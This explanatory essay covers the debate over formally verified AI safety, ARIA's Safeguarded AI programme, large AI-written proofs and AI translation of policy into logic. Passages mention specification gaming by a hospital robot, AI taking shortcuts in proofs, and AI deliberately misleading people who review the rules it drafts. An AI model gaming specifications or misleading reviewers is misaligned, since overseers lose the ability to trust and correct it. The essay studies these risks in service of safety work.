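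Guarantees that cover only a few steps are less of a problem if a simpler controller can take over from the complicated one driving the robot. The engineers then only have to prove, a few steps at a time, that the robot will stay where the simpler controller can bring it to safety. Stopping beside door 7, the fire exit, wouldn't count as safe, so the simpler controller would need a reliable way to move the robot away from it.

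### Can anyone prove that DNA is harmless?

Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, thinks such a proof would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus will do to someone would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, researchers could do little more than simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

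Omohundro answers that he and Tegmark had an easier task in mind. A biosafety board would list the sequences it considers safe, and engineers would prove that the machine makes nothing else. The proof requires no biology, and like the hospital's list of rooms that robots may enter, the board's list is still safe if someone forgets an entry. But the proof doesn't help the board decide which sequences are safe.

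Ammann suggests a way to check sequences that nobody has approved. A virus can infect people only if it can enter their cells, so a program could model how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells. If none of these interactions could let the virus in, the virus would be harmless. The program would model one step that every infection requires instead of the whole body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann says the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. It would also cover only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, which is using gene editing to insert a sequence directly into a human cell.

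The two sides also disagree about whether the known laws of physics are enough. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro argues that these laws already describe everything in ordinary human experience. Another commenter objects that nobody could work out from the laws alone how water freezes under pressure, because scientists also depend on measurements and on approximations that suit each problem. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly concede that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells.

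Dickson doubts that anyone could collect enough of these facts. After years of work, researchers at Google had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann replies that only exact predictions need complete data. The robot's braking rule supports her point, because it depends on where people are but not on the details of their brains.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer more generally that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would need an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. That is plausible, but the AI's model might be spread across a neural network in a form nobody can read. Verification also differs from attack because it has to rule out every plan that could do harm, not just find one that works.

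### Harm in an open world

Even a perfect world model needs a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A specification could instead forbid advice the chatbot "believes" is harmful, but someone would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes. Dickson adds that a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people, and that a developer can't know where a chatbot's reply will end up.

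The problem also arises with software. One of Dickson's commenters considers a program that interacts with other computers over the internet. Engineers could prove that it never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it would be much harder to prove that no sequence of its ordinary requests ever triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. The proof would have to cover all the software the program might affect, and it would also need a definition of "harm".

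Ammann responds that engineers could define only the situations a particular system must avoid, rather than everything people value. She thinks this approach suits electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is good and chaos doesn't dominate, but is poorly suited to chatbots and to problems that depend on what individual people do. Critics and defenders therefore agree that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, even though most people use advanced AI through them.

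Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely. This should reduce specification gaming, because a system that has done so has no reason to seek a higher score. Once every exit is clear, the hospital robot can't gain anything by trying to clear them further. But it would still look for the fastest deliveries that the specification allows, and might find the nine-second loophole that way.

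### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, first points out that even a small language model has billions of numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating those numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the mathematics, but the conclusions wouldn't apply to the rounded numbers that computers use. Omohundro agrees that verifying such networks directly is unlikely to be practical. In his design, the network must supply a proof with each solution, and a small program checks the proof before anything happens.

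Hatfield-Dodds's main objection is that a world model has "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a written model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

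Both points seem right, and they are compatible. A nurse who reads the robot's model could object that patients in wheelchairs go faster than 2 metres per second, and asking for such objections is also a way to follow Hatfield-Dodds's recommendation. The danger is that people may trust a list of assumptions more because a theorem comes with it.

Users also need to know whether a proof describes the machine they are using. Dickson points out that a buyer can't easily inspect every transistor of a DNA synthesizer, and someone who uses an AI over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to a particular system, but accepts that people would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

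Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified software could replace general AI, because machine learning does some things better. Omohundro wants to keep machine learning but have powerful AIs work only on formally stated problems and return solutions with proofs. This could work well for a timetable or a circuit. But a request for help with a condolence letter has no formal statement, so people would presumably take such requests to an AI that doesn't give proofs.

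After more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025, Song and colleagues wrote that formal verification gives a 100% guarantee under stated assumptions, but that current methods can't provide strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems behave. They were more hopeful about proving properties of the code that AI writes, and most of the progress since then has been in that area.

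### From power grids to cybersecurity

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British research agency ARIA. Under Dalrymple, its first leader, the programme set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could run systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely.

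The programme has changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled a call for teams to develop specialized AI and moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA later dropped a planned second call for projects that control physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects to prove the security of real software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. Ammann has taken over as director, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

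ARIA says it made this change because AI has advanced faster than expected and cybersecurity has become urgent. So although the change looks like a retreat to the domain where critics always thought proof would work, it isn't evidence that physical guarantees are impossible. The programme will test those guarantees less, but a few earlier projects on physical systems are continuing, including one that models pharmaceutical supply chains after interviews with more than 80 people who work in them.

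### Proofs by the million lines

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but thought it would give major help with models and specifications only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late. He was right about proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs suits language models especially well, because a checking program rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. In September 2026 Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

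People can trust the result without reading those lines. They do need to check that the computer proved the right statement, which is the short claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2.

Software proofs are also getting much larger. The seL4 kernel took 20 person-years to verify. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the length of the kernel's proof as 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C code, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. The proofs for 123 open-source libraries that Anthropic and the company Theorem announced in October 2026 total about 180 million lines, roughly 900 times as many as seL4's.

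These libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watch for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. The proofs rule out crashes, misuse of memory, and failures of the programs' built-in checks. Each proof covers inputs of up to 64 megabytes, or about 500 million bits, which amounts to roughly 2 to the power of 500 million cases. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including one in the libexpat library that could have let an attacker overflow the program's memory.

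The comparison with seL4 is imperfect because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires, while most of the new proofs show only that a program doesn't fail in certain ways. An image decoder that always returned a blank picture could meet that weaker requirement. Claude went further with the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression library, and proved that it conforms to a published standard.

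In both cases, people had done most of the validation beforehand. Everyone agrees that a software library shouldn't crash, and programmers have used the zlib standard for decades. Nobody has published a standard for how a robot should behave around patients, so a hospital would have to work that out before it could benefit from easily produced proofs.

### When AI writes the rules

AI can also draft the rules, usually by translating ordinary text into logic. A proof checker doesn't protect against mistakes here, because it takes the rules as given. Suppose a hospital's policy says that visitors may enter an isolation room only if they wear a mask:

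- Correct translation: MayEnter(v) → WearsMask(v)
- Wrong translation: WearsMask(v) → MayEnter(v)

The wrong version lets in anyone with a mask, even someone another rule is meant to keep out, and the engine would reason from it without reporting an error.

Amazon Web Services has sold a system that relies on such translations since 2025. A language model turns a company's written policy into rules, which people can review and correct. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, a model translates the answer too, and a logic program checks it against the rules. Amazon advertises accuracy of up to 99%. Its researchers reported that a version that translates each answer several times and compares the results was over 99% sound on their benchmarks, meaning it very rarely approved an invalid answer.

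If 1% of verdicts were wrong, a hospital that checked 1,000 answers a day would get ten wrong verdicts daily. This might be acceptable for questions about visiting hours but not for doses of insulin. Repeating the translation removes only mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. If a sentence in the policy is ambiguous, every translation may contain the same misreading.

Translation goes wrong even in mathematics, which is more precise than hospital policy, as the faulty statements in *Formal Conjectures* showed. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a similar problem in a project to verify the mathematics behind the company's system VEIL. A mistake in the part that readers had to trust made one theorem weaker than the version in the company's paper, though Claude proved the stronger version anyway. The team never caught Claude taking a shortcut that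 would have compromised the proofs. They found most of the problems only after building a tool to help people audit the project.

Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit carefully. Suppose a model writes 500 rules about the hospital in an hour and a fire officer needs five minutes to check each one. The review would take about 42 hours, even if the proofs were instant.

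AI can also speed up this work. Ammann wants it to search for counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For example, the officer might review an AI-generated floor plan with two robots parked just outside an exit and decide whether that should be allowed. Most people could do this more easily than they could read a formula. Ammann doesn't want to automate the modelling completely, because an AI could make mistakes or deliberately mislead people. The AI might also choose its examples using the same incomplete information about the hospital that it used to write the rules. If that information didn't include the fact that a fire alarm closes the doors on both sides of door 7, the officer might never see an example of a robot trapped between them.
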